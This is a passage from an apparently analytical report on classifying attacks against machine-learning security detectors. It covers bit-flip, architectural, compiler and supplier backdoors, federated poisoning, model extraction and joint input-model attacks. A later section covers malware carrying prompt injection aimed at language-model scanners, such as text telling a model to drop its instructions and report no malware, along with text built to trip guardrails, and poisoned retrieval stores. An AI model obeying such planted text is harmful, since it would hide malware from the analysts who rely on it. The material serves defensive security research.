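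OneFlip is hybrid and GPUHammer is model-level, even though both flip one bit. GPUHammer needs no change to the input, whereas OneFlip needs a trigger in the input as well as the flip. On a dataset with ten classes, Li and colleagues found that the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, about what guessing would achieve, but together they succeeded 99.96% of the time. A precise attack doesn't always need a trigger. *Aegis* (2023) describes an earlier bit-flip attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen item without changing that item. This might be enough for a malware author who has only one file to deliver.

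These success rates may not carry over to other machines. Every memory chip has its own pattern of weak bits, and hammering usually flips some that the attacker didn't want to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues argue in *ROBBIN* (2026) that earlier results typically come from one favourable device. Their method first maps a chip's weak bits, then takes all of them into account when planning the attack. It succeeded close to 90% of the time on each of three chips and kept ordinary accuracy above 83%. That success rate is probably a better guide than 99.6% to what an attacker could achieve on an unfamiliar machine, although it comes from one dataset of small images.

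An operator could hardly miss the effect of GPUHammer. A detector with only two verdicts would probably start flagging everything or nothing, since one enormous weight can push all scores to the same side. OneFlip leaves verdicts on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker can flip the bit between two periodic checks of the model. Roy and colleagues say such attacks leave no forensic traces. That seems right for the model file on disk, but a copy of the memory taken while the fault was present would differ from that file.

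A Rowhammer attacker changes the weights by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, without writing to the weights themselves. The change still counts as direct under the assignment rule, because it doesn't come from the detector processing an altered input or training example. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario that is harder to classify, in which a malicious prompt exploits a software bug to trigger these memory accesses and flip bits in a model's weights. The attacker has sent only an input, so the rule, read literally, makes this a data-level attack. The record should also state that the weights changed, or whoever repairs the system may block the prompt and leave the damaged model running.

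### Architecture and compiled code

A network's architecture is the plan of its layers and connections. Developers often copy one from public code and train it on their own data, so an attacker may only need to publish code that others reuse. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor hidden in the architecture, where an added connection carries the original image straight to a late layer. The connection applies a fixed calculation that doesn't depend on the trained weights and gives roughly zero unless the image contains a small checkerboard. If it does, the calculation produces a number large enough to override the rest of the network.

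They compared this architectural backdoor with one planted through poisoned data and one made by editing weights by hand. On images from ten classes, the trigger reduced accuracy to about 10% with the altered architecture or the poisoned data, and to 19.6% with the edited weights. Fine-tuning on new data removed the hand-edited backdoor after a single pass and the poisoned one gradually. When the defender discarded all the weights and retrained on photographs of faces, only the architectural backdoor survived. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning alone won't remove such a backdoor.

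As the toy detector showed, retraining on the recorded data removes a fault caused by edited weights but not one caused by poisoned examples. An architectural backdoor also survives this retraining. If the fault returns, the defender can therefore retrain the same architecture on data from a trusted source. A fault that remains after that must come from the architecture, the training code or an ordinary weakness that no attacker planted.

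The backdoor in these experiments makes the network give wrong answers, but the attacker can't choose which ones. This is a serious limitation against a malware detector, because the attacker needs the answer to be "benign". Anyone who reads the design carefully can also see the extra connection, though software now generates some architectures that people find very hard to follow.

Many networks also pass through a compiler, which translates them into fast instructions for a particular chip. Compilers rearrange arithmetic, and because computers round their results, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that amplify these differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every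 time, and verdicts on normal inputs stayed the same.

The attacker in this case needs only to supply the model. The attacker directly changes the supplied model and the input that carries the trigger, and the compiler's changes follow from those made to the model. A customer who tests the model as delivered will miss the attack, because only the compiled version misbehaves, and only on the trigger. Different answers from the two versions don't prove an attack, however. Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular public models, with no attacker involved, and in 31 of them found inputs on which compilation changed the answer.

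### Models from a dishonest supplier

A supplier who trains a model controls its parameters, architecture and training procedure. The customer typically checks the model's accuracy on test data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain a backdoor that no practical test of the finished model can reveal.

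In their definition, the supplier produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and quickly compute a nearby input x′ that reverses the verdict:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where the two verdicts are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier without the key. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

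The strength of the result depends on what the customer can inspect. If the customer can only submit inputs and see verdicts, the theorem covers every classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and which much of cryptography depends on. The supplier adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the key can produce one, so testers have practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

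Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for a customer who can read all the weights and the training data, but only for particular kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of these uses random Fourier features, meaning that its first layer applies randomly chosen weights and then cosines. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This is a model-level change because those numbers are part of the training procedure. The attacker then also needs x′.

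These are theorems rather than experimental results, and the stronger one doesn't cover decision trees or deep networks trained in the usual way. Also, x′ is a list of numbers, so a malware author would still have to build a working file that produces it. Even so, the theorems show that a clean inspection doesn't prove a supplied model has no backdoor.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change its weights. The hand-edited backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues removed in one pass of training had no such protection. If fine-tuning leaves a model unchanged, the customer has reason to be suspicious.

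Someone other than the supplier can tamper with a model by replacing the file on a download site. Comparing that file with the original release would expose the change. If the supplier is dishonest, the original release is corrupt and the customer has no clean copy to compare it with. Some model files can carry program code that runs when someone loads them. If that code steals passwords but doesn't change the detector's verdicts, the file contains ordinary malware and the model hasn't been attacked.

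A supplied model can also carry a backdoor from a data-level attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes PDF malware detectors whose backdoors came from training on poisoned files with correct labels.

### Dishonest updates in federated learning

In federated learning, an update is the change that a participant's private training makes to the shared parameters. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, explain that the server usually combines these updates by averaging them. If n participants count equally and send updates u₁ to uₙ, the new parameters are

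θ_new = θ + (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose three companies train the toy detector together, and two of them have no changes to send. The third can move the shared bias from −1.0 to −3.6 by sending a change of −7.8, because the three changes average to −7.8 / 3 = −2.6. It needs only the access that every participant has.

Suppose the dishonest company wants only to lower the shared weight for packed code from 1.5 to 0.9. It needs an update of −1.8 for that weight, which it could produce in two ways.

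| What the company does | What the server receives | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Labels its packed malware "benign" and trains as agreed, which lowers the weight by 1.8 | −1.8 for packed code, 0 for everything else | Data-level (training-data attack) |
| Leaves its data alone and writes −1.8 into the update | −1.8 for packed code, 0 for everything else | Model-level |

The messages are identical, so the server can't tell which attack took place. An investigator with access to the company's machines could rerun the training on its stored data and check whether it produces the same update. The size of an update can hint at an attack on the model itself only if it falls outside the range that training on relabelled data could produce, and −7.8 may be far outside that range.

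Many authors use the same name for data-level and model-level attacks. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar et al., 2026) has a participant flip the labels on its own traffic records and calls this model poisoning. The usage makes sense from the server operator's position, because the operator sees only updates and can only accept, reject or shrink them. But the participant may itself be a victim, and the shared name doesn't distinguish an outsider who can corrupt its labels from someone who controls the software that sends its updates.

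In *BRFID*, three simulated participants each trained 100 decision trees to recognise network attacks, and the server combined the predictions of all 300 by vote. When one participant flipped some of its labels, the shared detector's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96% at every level of flipping, because the other participants' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's 100. The、accuracy of the attacker's own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33% when it flipped 60% of its labels, and this figure is easy to mistake for the shared detector's accuracy.

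Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could test each participant's model on a common set of examples and look for such a drop. The drop is obvious when 60% of labels are flipped, but at 20% the attacker's trees still scored 99.82%, and a server might not detect the attack. The study is a single simulation, and it pools trees instead of averaging parameters. Averaging lacks the protection of a vote among trees, and the researchers expect the attack to harm it more.

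*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tests attacks on model updates in a federated intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. At an attack rate of 50%, the undefended system performed poorly whether or not the participants had similar data, and the defended one did much better. That rate is a severe test. A single dishonest participant among hundreds would have far less influence on a plain average of the updates unless it scaled up its own.

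### How much of the evidence comes from security detectors

Outside federated learning, only one of these experiments changed the parameters of a security detector directly.

| Work | What the researchers tested | Direct change to the model | Must the input change too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costales and colleagues | PDF malware detector, image classifiers, steering model | Weights in memory | Yes |
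| Rakin and colleagues | Image classifier | 13 bits | No |
| Lin and colleagues (GPUHammer) | Image classifiers | One bit | No |
| Li and colleagues (OneFlip) | Image classifiers | One bit | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues | Image classifiers | Many bits | Yes |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Image and face classifiers | Architecture | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly image classifiers | Supplied model | Yes |
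| Goldwasser and colleagues | None (theorems) | Added component or random numbers | Yes |

Changing a detector's parameters can change its verdicts, as the toy detector's arithmetic shows. The success rates from the memory-fault experiments may not carry over, because many malware detectors, including the one in *EMBER2024*, consist of decision trees, and none of the experiments attacked trees. A bit flip could turn the number stored at the end of one branch into an enormous one, which would then decide the verdict on every file that reached that branch. Trees are therefore probably not immune, but the damage might be narrower than in a neural network because files that took other branches would be unaffected.

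The evidence on triggers is also limited, because programs are harder to alter than pictures. Even the PDF experiment put the trigger in lists of features rather than in finished documents. The experiments don't show how often attackers get the access they need, either. A scanner on an office laptop rarely shares its memory with a stranger's program, but one on rented cloud hardware might.

### Extraction and model inversion

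If the toy detector returns its scores, an attacker can extract the model with five files. A file with none of the four features scores −1.0, which is the bias. The other four files, each with a different one of the features, score 1.0, 0.5, −2.0 and −1.8, and subtracting the bias from these scores gives the four weights. The attacker then has a full copy of the model without having changed the detector.

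Model inversion uses a model's outputs to recover information about its training data. The toy detector has too few numbers to reveal much, but a spam filter trained on private mail might reveal some of what people wrote.

Extraction and inversion can be classed as model-level attacks for three reasons. Breier and colleagues regard the model as an asset, an intruder who can read a model file can often overwrite it too, and the scheme has no other place for these attacks.

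Against this, neither attack leaves anything in the model to find or repair. An investigator would look for an unusual series of queries instead.

Attacks that only read information, such as model extraction, can also be classified without assigning them a level. Alhawas and Rassam sort attacks by goal into integrity, privacy, availability and communication, and these attacks fit naturally under privacy. Banerjee and colleagues group extraction with data poisoning because both work through a model's inputs and outputs, and they keep it separate from attacks on the underlying software and hardware. Their grouping is nearly the opposite of one that places extraction with model tampering.

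In a classification based on what the attacker changes, the case against calling inversion a model-level attack is stronger than the case for it. The record for inversion should therefore give the attack's name but no level, as should the record for extraction. The same applies when a thief copies the model file from a server. If the thief then edits the weights, that edit is a model-level attack.

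## Deciding whether an attack is a hybrid

Some attacks combine changes described in the previous three sections, such as an edited weight and an altered file. Authors often call these attacks hybrid, but they also use the word for several other combinations, so an attack that one paper calls hybrid may be an ordinary input attack in another.

### What authors mean by "hybrid"

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies of attacks and defences for networked industrial equipment. It sorts attacks into seven types, mostly by how the attacker generates them, such as by following a model's gradient or by training a second network to produce convincing fakes. It classes an attack as hybrid if the attack combines at least two of the other six types in one pipeline. This rule is meant to stop the category from becoming a catch-all.

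One of the review's own examples seems to break this rule because it combines FGSM and PGD, both of which the review lists as gradient-based. Another example uses an optimisation method and a generative network against intrusion detectors for industrial control systems. Both methods alter only the attacker's packets, so under the assignment rule this is an input attack, however many methods the attacker used.

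*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring the risks to a system that uses machine learning, defines a hybrid attack as one that can run in either a digital or a physical setting; it doesn't have to use both at once. For example, an attacker might design a pattern on a computer and then put it on a real object in front of a camera. Here too, the attacker changes only the item that the model evaluates.

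*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) uses "hybrid" to mean a combination of two search strategies. The attacker first designs an altered image on local models and tries it on the target. If that fails, the attacker uses the image as the starting point for a search that queries the target repeatedly. On a large image dataset, the local models alone fooled the target 3.4% of the time. One query-based search method succeeded every time with or without the local models, but using them reduced the average number of queries from 18,797 to 14,430. With a different search method on images of digits, the local models raised the success rate from 91.3% to 98.9%. In every case the attacker changed only the image.

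### Removing one change at a time

Under the strict definition, a hybrid attack needs changes at more than one level to succeed. An investigator can test this by undoing each change in turn, keeping the others, and checking whether the attack still works. The investigator then classifies the attack by the changes it needs.

The malicious file in the toy example has the suspicious call and packed code, and scores 2.5. Suppose its author wants to keep both, so they add the certificate field and the common library to the file and poison the training data to lower the weight for the suspicious call from 2.0 to 1.2.

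| Changes in place | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 | 2.5 | Flagged |
| Two benign features | 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 1.0 | 0.7 | Flagged |
| Poisoned weight | 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.0 | 1.7 | Flagged |
| Both | 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 1.0 | −0.1 | Passes |

Undoing either change gives a score above 0, so both are necessary, but only for this version of the attack. If the attacker had been willing to unpack the code, the file would have scored −0.8 with both benign features and no poisoning. The test classifies the attack that took place and doesn't show what else the attacker could have done.

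Changes can work together in two ways. Let w be the list of weights and x the list of features. If an attacker changes them by Δw and Δx, the score changes by

w·Δx + Δw·x + Δw·Δx

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The first term is the effect of altering the file alone, and the second is the effect of altering the weights alone. The third is zero unless both changes affect the same feature. In the table, the three terms are −1.8, −0.8 and 0, so the two effects simply add up.

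A backdoor relies on the third term. In the earlier example of a poisoned backdoor, the weight for the certificate field moved from −1.0 to −2.5, and the attacker then added the field to the malware. The three terms are −1.0, 0 and −1.5, which together lower the file's score from 2.5 to 0.0. The second term is zero because the new weight has no effect on a file without the field.

The test can give the wrong answer if an attacker does more than necessary. Suppose an insider lowers the bias to −3.6 and the malware's author, who doesn't know this, unpacks the file and adds both benign features. Either change would have been enough, since the first alone gives −0.1 and the second alone gives −0.8. Undoing either one alone leaves the attack successful, which suggests that neither mattered. The investigator should keep removing changes until every remaining change is necessary for the attack to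 succeed, then repeat the process in a different order to find other such sets. An attack is hybrid only if every set spans more than one level. This example has two sets, one at each level, so the record should list two separate attacks.

Most experiments report success rates, so the investigator also has to decide how high a rate counts as success. The threshold hardly matters for OneFlip, the one-bit backdoor, because the trigger and the flip each did little better than guessing when used alone and almost always worked when used together. When the rates are closer, the investigator should include them in the record.

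Shapira and colleagues use similar logic to score how feasible an attack is. They rate each requirement from 0 to 1 and multiply the ratings, so one missing requirement makes the attack infeasible. In their list, planting a backdoor through data requires the attacker to be able to alter the training data and submit the trigger. Ratings of 0.5 and 0.8 for these would contribute 0.4 to the product. But they also include ratings for the attacker's knowledge and the feedback from the model, neither of which involves changing anything, so having many requirements doesn't make an attack hybrid.

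### Whether inputs and training data are one level or two

Both changes in the table are to data. If data counts as one level, the attack is data-level, and the record should give both subtypes. If inputs and training data count as separate levels, the attack is hybrid. The attack can't be classified from its scores. If an insider had typed 1.2 into the model file instead of poisoning the training data, every score would be the same, but the attack would be hybrid under either definition.

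The argument for two levels is based on the differences in access and timing. A defender who is told only that an attack is "data-level" may check the submitted file and forget the training set.

If training data and inputs count as separate levels, every backdoor planted through data becomes a hybrid, and the term no longer shows whether an attacker tampered with the model. The same reasoning would also split the model into two levels. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes an attacker who designs two versions of a model together. The attacker releases the first version, which doesn't give the attacker's chosen answer for the target item. A bit flip in memory then turns it into the second version, which does. Both changes are necessary, and they happen at different times and require different access, but both are changes to the model. If these are grounds for separating training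 data from inputs, they are also grounds for separating the released model from the running one. That would give four levels, and most two-step attacks would then be hybrids.

A single data level with recorded subtypes avoids this, and a reader who prefers two levels can still reclassify the attack from the record.

### Five patterns that look like hybrids

| Pattern | Necessary direct changes | Data as one level | Inputs and training data as two levels |
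|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted through data, plus its trigger | Training examples and item judged | Data-level, both subtypes | Hybrid |
| Backdoor written into parameters, plus its trigger | Parameters and item judged | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Extraction followed by evasion | Item judged | Data-level (input attack) | Input attack |
| Poisoning that worsens privacy leakage | Training examples | Data-level (training-data attack) | Training-data attack |
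| Item that must pass the detector and then retrain it | One item with two roles | Data-level, both subtypes | Unclear |

In the poisoned toy backdoor, the malicious file scores 1.5 with the certificate field and the original weight, and 2.5 with the poisoned weight and no field. The detector flags it both times, so both changes are necessary to evade it. The scores would be the same if the attacker had written the weight into the model file, so the category depends on how the weight changed.

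Bit-flip attacks that need no trigger are model-level. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports one that succeeded every time against an image classifier, with an average of 7.37 flipped bits. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method with two versions that need different labels. The version that makes the model misclassify a single unaltered item is model-level, while the version that chooses the bit flips and a trigger together is hybrid.

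Whether an attack is a hybrid sometimes depends on the input. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes an attack that flips bits in a network to make it easier to fool with altered inputs while preserving its accuracy on ordinary ones. If an altered input would have fooled the original network anyway, the flips weren't necessary and the attack is data-level. If the input fools only the weakened network, the attack is a hybrid.

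**Extraction followed by evasion** is an attack chain, a sequence in which one step prepares the next. An attacker copies a detector by querying it, uses the copy to design a malicious file, and submits the file to the original. The finished file would pass the original even if the attacker had never made a copy, so the only necessary change is to the file.

The attacker might never have found that file without the copy of the model, but the removal test undoes only changes, not what the attacker learned. The clearest record lists the steps in order, as "extraction, then input attack", so an investigator knows to look for the queries used to copy the model as well as the file.

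*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes a poisoning attack that worsens privacy leakage. The attacker adds examples to a training set to learn about other people's examples in it. The attack is easiest to follow with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the majority label among the k most similar training examples. Suppose a spam filter uses k = 3, and an attacker wants to know whether it was trained on a particular email, whose correct label would be "wanted". The attacker adds two copies of the email, one labelled "wanted" and one "spam", and a slightly different version labelled "spam".

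If the original was in the training set, the three nearest examples are the original and the two copies, and "wanted" wins by two to one. If it wasn't, the third neighbour is the slightly altered version, and "spam" wins. The attacker submits the email and can tell from the verdict whether the original was in the training set. This always works if no other training example is closer than the altered version. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, for some items, an attacker who can't poison the data does no better than chance.

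Whether poisoning is necessary is less clear-cut for neural networks, where it can depend on the attacker's aim. On a standard set of small images, the attacker could identify 7% of the training examples without poisoning and 59% with eight poisoned examples per target, in both cases mistaking only 0.1% of the other images for training examples. The attacker needed poisoning to identify half the training examples at that error rate, but not to beat chance, since 7% is already far above 0.1%.

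Poisoning training data and then querying the model to infer membership is not a hybrid attack. The queries don't change the data or the model, so if the poisoning was necessary, this is a training-data attack with a privacy goal. If it wasn't, the attack is only membership inference, which has no level. Tramèr and colleagues say they connect research on integrity with research on privacy, and someone who classifies attacks by goal could fairly call the result a hybrid.

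Some detectors learn from the items they judge. Zaheer, Nwokoye and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Online AutoML and Adversarial Robustness for IoT* that attackers can feed such detectors contaminated samples to degrade the model gradually or force resource-intensive retraining. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe a related route in industry, where an attacker falsifies live sensor readings and the operator later retrains the model on them. They say this route needs more study, and their review includes only one study of falsified readings.

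If a spam filter treats every email it lets through as an example of wanted mail, a spammer preparing next month's campaign needs today's email to pass and the filter to then learn from it. If the email is blocked, the filter will learn it as spam. The gradual attack on the traffic detector in *ANTIDOTE* also had to evade detection to influence later training, because that detector dropped flagged traffic from its next training set.

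An investigator can check both roles by retraining the filter without the email and seeing whether the later campaign still gets through, then retraining it with the email labelled as spam and checking again. This pattern is awkward for anyone who counts inputs and training data as two levels, because it is hard to see how the spammer's single change to one email could be a combination.

### Designing the input and the model together

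*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of how input and model changes interact. In its attack, the attacker builds a corrupted model, gets a victim to adopt it, and later submits altered inputs. Under the assignment rule, this attack is hybrid when both changes are necessary, because the attacker supplies the model directly. Pang and colleagues also count a model corrupted through its training data as a "poisoned model", so they treat all backdoors as combinations of input and model attacks.

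They describe three things that the attacker wants. The model should confidently give the attacker's chosen answer, the altered input should look like the original, and the corrupted model should behave normally on everything else. An attacker can't have all three, because without any change to the input or the model the answer stays the same. The attack looks for the best compromise:

minimise ℓ(x; θ) + λℓ_f(x) + νℓ_s(θ) over x and θ

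Here ℓ is small when the model confidently gives the attacker's chosen answer, ℓ_f measures how much the input changes, and ℓ_s measures how much the model's other verdicts change. The attacker sets λ and ν according to how much each kind of damage matters. The attack is an ordinary input attack if the model can't be changed, and relies on the model alone if the input can't be changed.

Optimizing the input and the model at the same time is difficult, so the attack alternates between them. It adjusts the input while the model stays fixed, then retrains the model on the original data mixed with copies of the adjusted input. It usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

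Pang and colleagues tested the attack on two image sets of everyday objects and animals, one of skin lesions and one of traffic signs. For each set, they chose 1,000 test images at random and gave each a random wrong label as the attacker's target. They measured each kind of damage as a fraction of the damage an attack using only that kind of change would cause.

In the experiments, a small change to the input could replace a large change to the model, and vice versa. This is called the leverage effect. On traffic signs, with the required confidence at 90%, accepting 5% of the usual change to the input reduced the disturbance to other verdicts by more than 48 percentage points. This preserved very little accuracy in absolute terms, because changing only the model had lowered it by just 0.27 percentage points. The effect could matter more on the dataset where changing only the model lowered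 accuracy by 3.83 points.

They also found that altering both the input and the model achieved more than altering either alone, which they call the amplification effect. On skin lesions, with each kind of damage limited to 20% of its usual amount, altering only the input gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the attacker's answer, altering only the model gave about 0.4, and altering both gave more than 0.8. Within these limits, an attack needs both changes if success requires a confidence of 0.75, but either change alone is enough if success requires only 0.2.

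Pang and colleagues compared the joint attack with attacks designed to use a single change, which is more demanding than the removal test. Removing half of a joint attack would probably leave an attack weaker than these, because each half was designed to rely on the other.

### Why the two changes strengthen each other

Pang and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They treat the boundary between two verdicts as a flat surface, with the target item a distance h away on the side the attacker wants it to leave. An input attack moves the item across the boundary, while a model attack leaves the item in place and makes the boundary bulge out to reach it. Any other item inside the bulge also gets a new verdict.

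If the attacker moves the item a fraction z of the way, the bulge only has to be (1 − z)h high. With many features, the bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height, because the volume of a shallow bulge in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 50, moving the item 5% of the way leaves 0.95^25.5, or about 27%, of the original volume, so the attacker avoids about 73% of the side effects by making 5% of the change to the input. In two dimensions, the same move would avoid only about 7%.

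Pang and colleagues prove that the proportion saved always exceeds the proportion spent under their assumptions, which include a spherical bulge and other items spread evenly inside it, though real boundaries are messier. The proof also requires items that can move part of the way. Pixel values allow this, but a yes/no feature doesn't, such as the certificate field in the toy detector, which the malware writer either adds or leaves out.

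### Hiding a joint attack, and later tests

A joint attack can also spread the evidence between the input and the model. On one of the object sets, Pang and colleagues increased the change to the input from zero to 35% of the usual amount. A detector for suspicious inputs caught 53% of the attacks, up from 17%, while a detector for suspicious models caught 44%, down from 63%. An attacker who knew whether a defender checked inputs or models could shift more of the change to the one left unchecked.

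Retraining on altered inputs, a standard defence against input attacks, helped little against the joint attack. On skin lesions, an ordinary input attack succeeded less than 40% of the time against the retrained model, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a maximum change to the input about one thirtieth as large.

Pang and colleagues also used the method to improve an existing backdoor attack, which chose its trigger first and then retrained the model. Designing the trigger and the model together raised the success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points, with a trigger of the same size and transparency. They then combined a check on the model with a check on the inputs. The combination caught the improved backdoor slightly better than the input check alone, but did worse against the original.

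In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later compared eight backdoor attacks and 14 defences on a common platform. They again found that designing the trigger and the model together made attacks much more effective and harder to detect. This is useful support for the earlier finding, but some of the same researchers worked on both studies, and the platform includes their own attack.

*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed to replace the obvious square used in earlier attacks with a trigger that people would hardly notice. The method chooses which bits to flip at the same time as it chooses faint noise and small shifts in the positions of pixels, with a limit on each. It succeeded 95% of the time on a large image dataset with 10 flips among 88 million bits. The attacker has to know the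 model's parameters and where they are in memory.

All three of these studies used images. They make it likely that joint design would also help an attacker against a neural-network security detector, but the size of the benefit is unknown because programs are harder to alter than images.

### What to write beside the word "hybrid"

The word "hybrid" alone says too little in a record, because it could refer to two search strategies, a pattern that works on paper and on screen, a poisoned backdoor, or an edited model with a trigger. The record should therefore list the changes the attack requires next to the category, for example "hybrid: weights edited in memory, and trigger added to the PDF". If someone has tested the changes separately, the record should also give the success rate for each one alone and for the combination.

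One objection is that this makes the hybrid category redundant. Readers who know that an attacker edited weights and added a trigger can already tell that the attack is hybrid, but they couldn't work out those changes from the label alone.

The label "hybrid" adds little to a list of the attacker's changes. It implies that each change was necessary, which a list of everything the attacker touched would not. But a list of only the necessary changes gives the same information. The category is still worth keeping as a heading because it helps people search a large collection of records and prompts investigators who have found one cause to look for another. If a form has room for only one entry, it should be the list of changes, because readers can work out the category from that list under whichever definition they use.

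## Attacks outside the categories and facts the categories leave out

The three categories fit less well when attacks involve more than the detectors considered so far, which turn an item into numbers and score them with fixed parameters. Some newer detectors also read text or look up past cases, and some attackers target the software and people around the model.

### Text written for a language-model detector

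Some detectors pass the readable text in a file to a large language model and ask whether the file is malicious. The model receives the operator's question and the attacker's text as one input and can't reliably separate them, so an attacker can put instructions to the model in the file. This is called prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, by the person using the model, from indirect injection, through material the model reads. Malware containing such instructions uses indirect injection.

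Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained text telling any model that read it to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the text and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished. It collected files from the victim's computer but only printed them to the screen. The researchers could only guess why its author had added the text.

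Other attackers have tried the same technique. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces it to a different program, a short script with an opening comment saying that the code only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. The team collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Mascellino (2026), in *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, reports another case, a backdoor linked to North Korea.

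Under the assignment rule, these are all input attacks because the attacker changes only the file, but that category doesn't show how they work. A comment has no effect on the toy detector because none of its four features depends on comments. With a language model, the attacker can leave every sign of malware in place and try to change how the model responds to those signs. An investigator who looked only for disguised features would miss this, so the record should read "input attack, by prompt injection".

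Some attackers try to stop the detector from returning any verdict. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with text resembling a request for help with weapons. Many commercial models have a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks such requests. Cohen gave the same file to several models. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setup. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked the answer when Cohen used Gemini through the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a similar trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

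This attack succeeds only if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as a pass. If the software sends unanswered files to another scanner or a person, the attacker gains at most a delay. This is still an input attack, but the weakness to fix is the software's rule for handling missing answers. According to an analysis of such a file quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), signatures and behavioural rules still work. SC Media attributes the analysis to researchers at Socket, a software security company.

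An attack may also do more harm than causing a wrong verdict. Check Point Research worries that if a model has permission to run commands on an analyst's computer, injected text might make it run the attacker's commands. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) argues more generally that definitions based on altered inputs to a fixed model miss failures in systems that act on their own decisions. The argument is mainly conceptual, and the paper's experiments cover only standard attacks on image classifiers.

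### Poisoned documents in a reference store

A detector can also look up similar past cases before it judges an item. When a language model uses the retrieved cases to write its answer, this is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (August 2026), Apurba, Hasan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can add to the store of cases. They suggest an attacker might do this through an outside threat feed or a knowledge base that several security teams share.

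Their detector turns each network flow into a text description and finds the five most similar descriptions in a store of 2,000 labelled flows. It gives these to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, which names the type of traffic. The store had 200 flows of each of ten types, one benign and nine malicious. The researchers tested the detector on 499 flows, about 50 of each type, and ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

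The poisoning added attack descriptions labelled "benign" to the store from which the detector retrieves documents. These descriptions still resembled attacks, so the detector retrieved them when similar attacks arrived. The defence gives each retrieved document a suspicion score and moves suspicious ones down the ranking. Its main check is whether a document's content is closer to another type of traffic than to the type on its label.

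The table gives the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the ten types. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | With defence | Reported "recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 | – |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 |
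| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 |

"Recovery" is the defended detector's score divided by the undefended detector's score with a clean store. At 30% poisoning, recovery was 0.57, but the detector with no defence kept 0.62 of its clean score, so the 0.57 does not mean that the defence repaired over half the damage. The defence made almost no difference at 5% poisoning and made the detector slightly worse at higher rates. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that moving documents down the ranking can displace useful ones.

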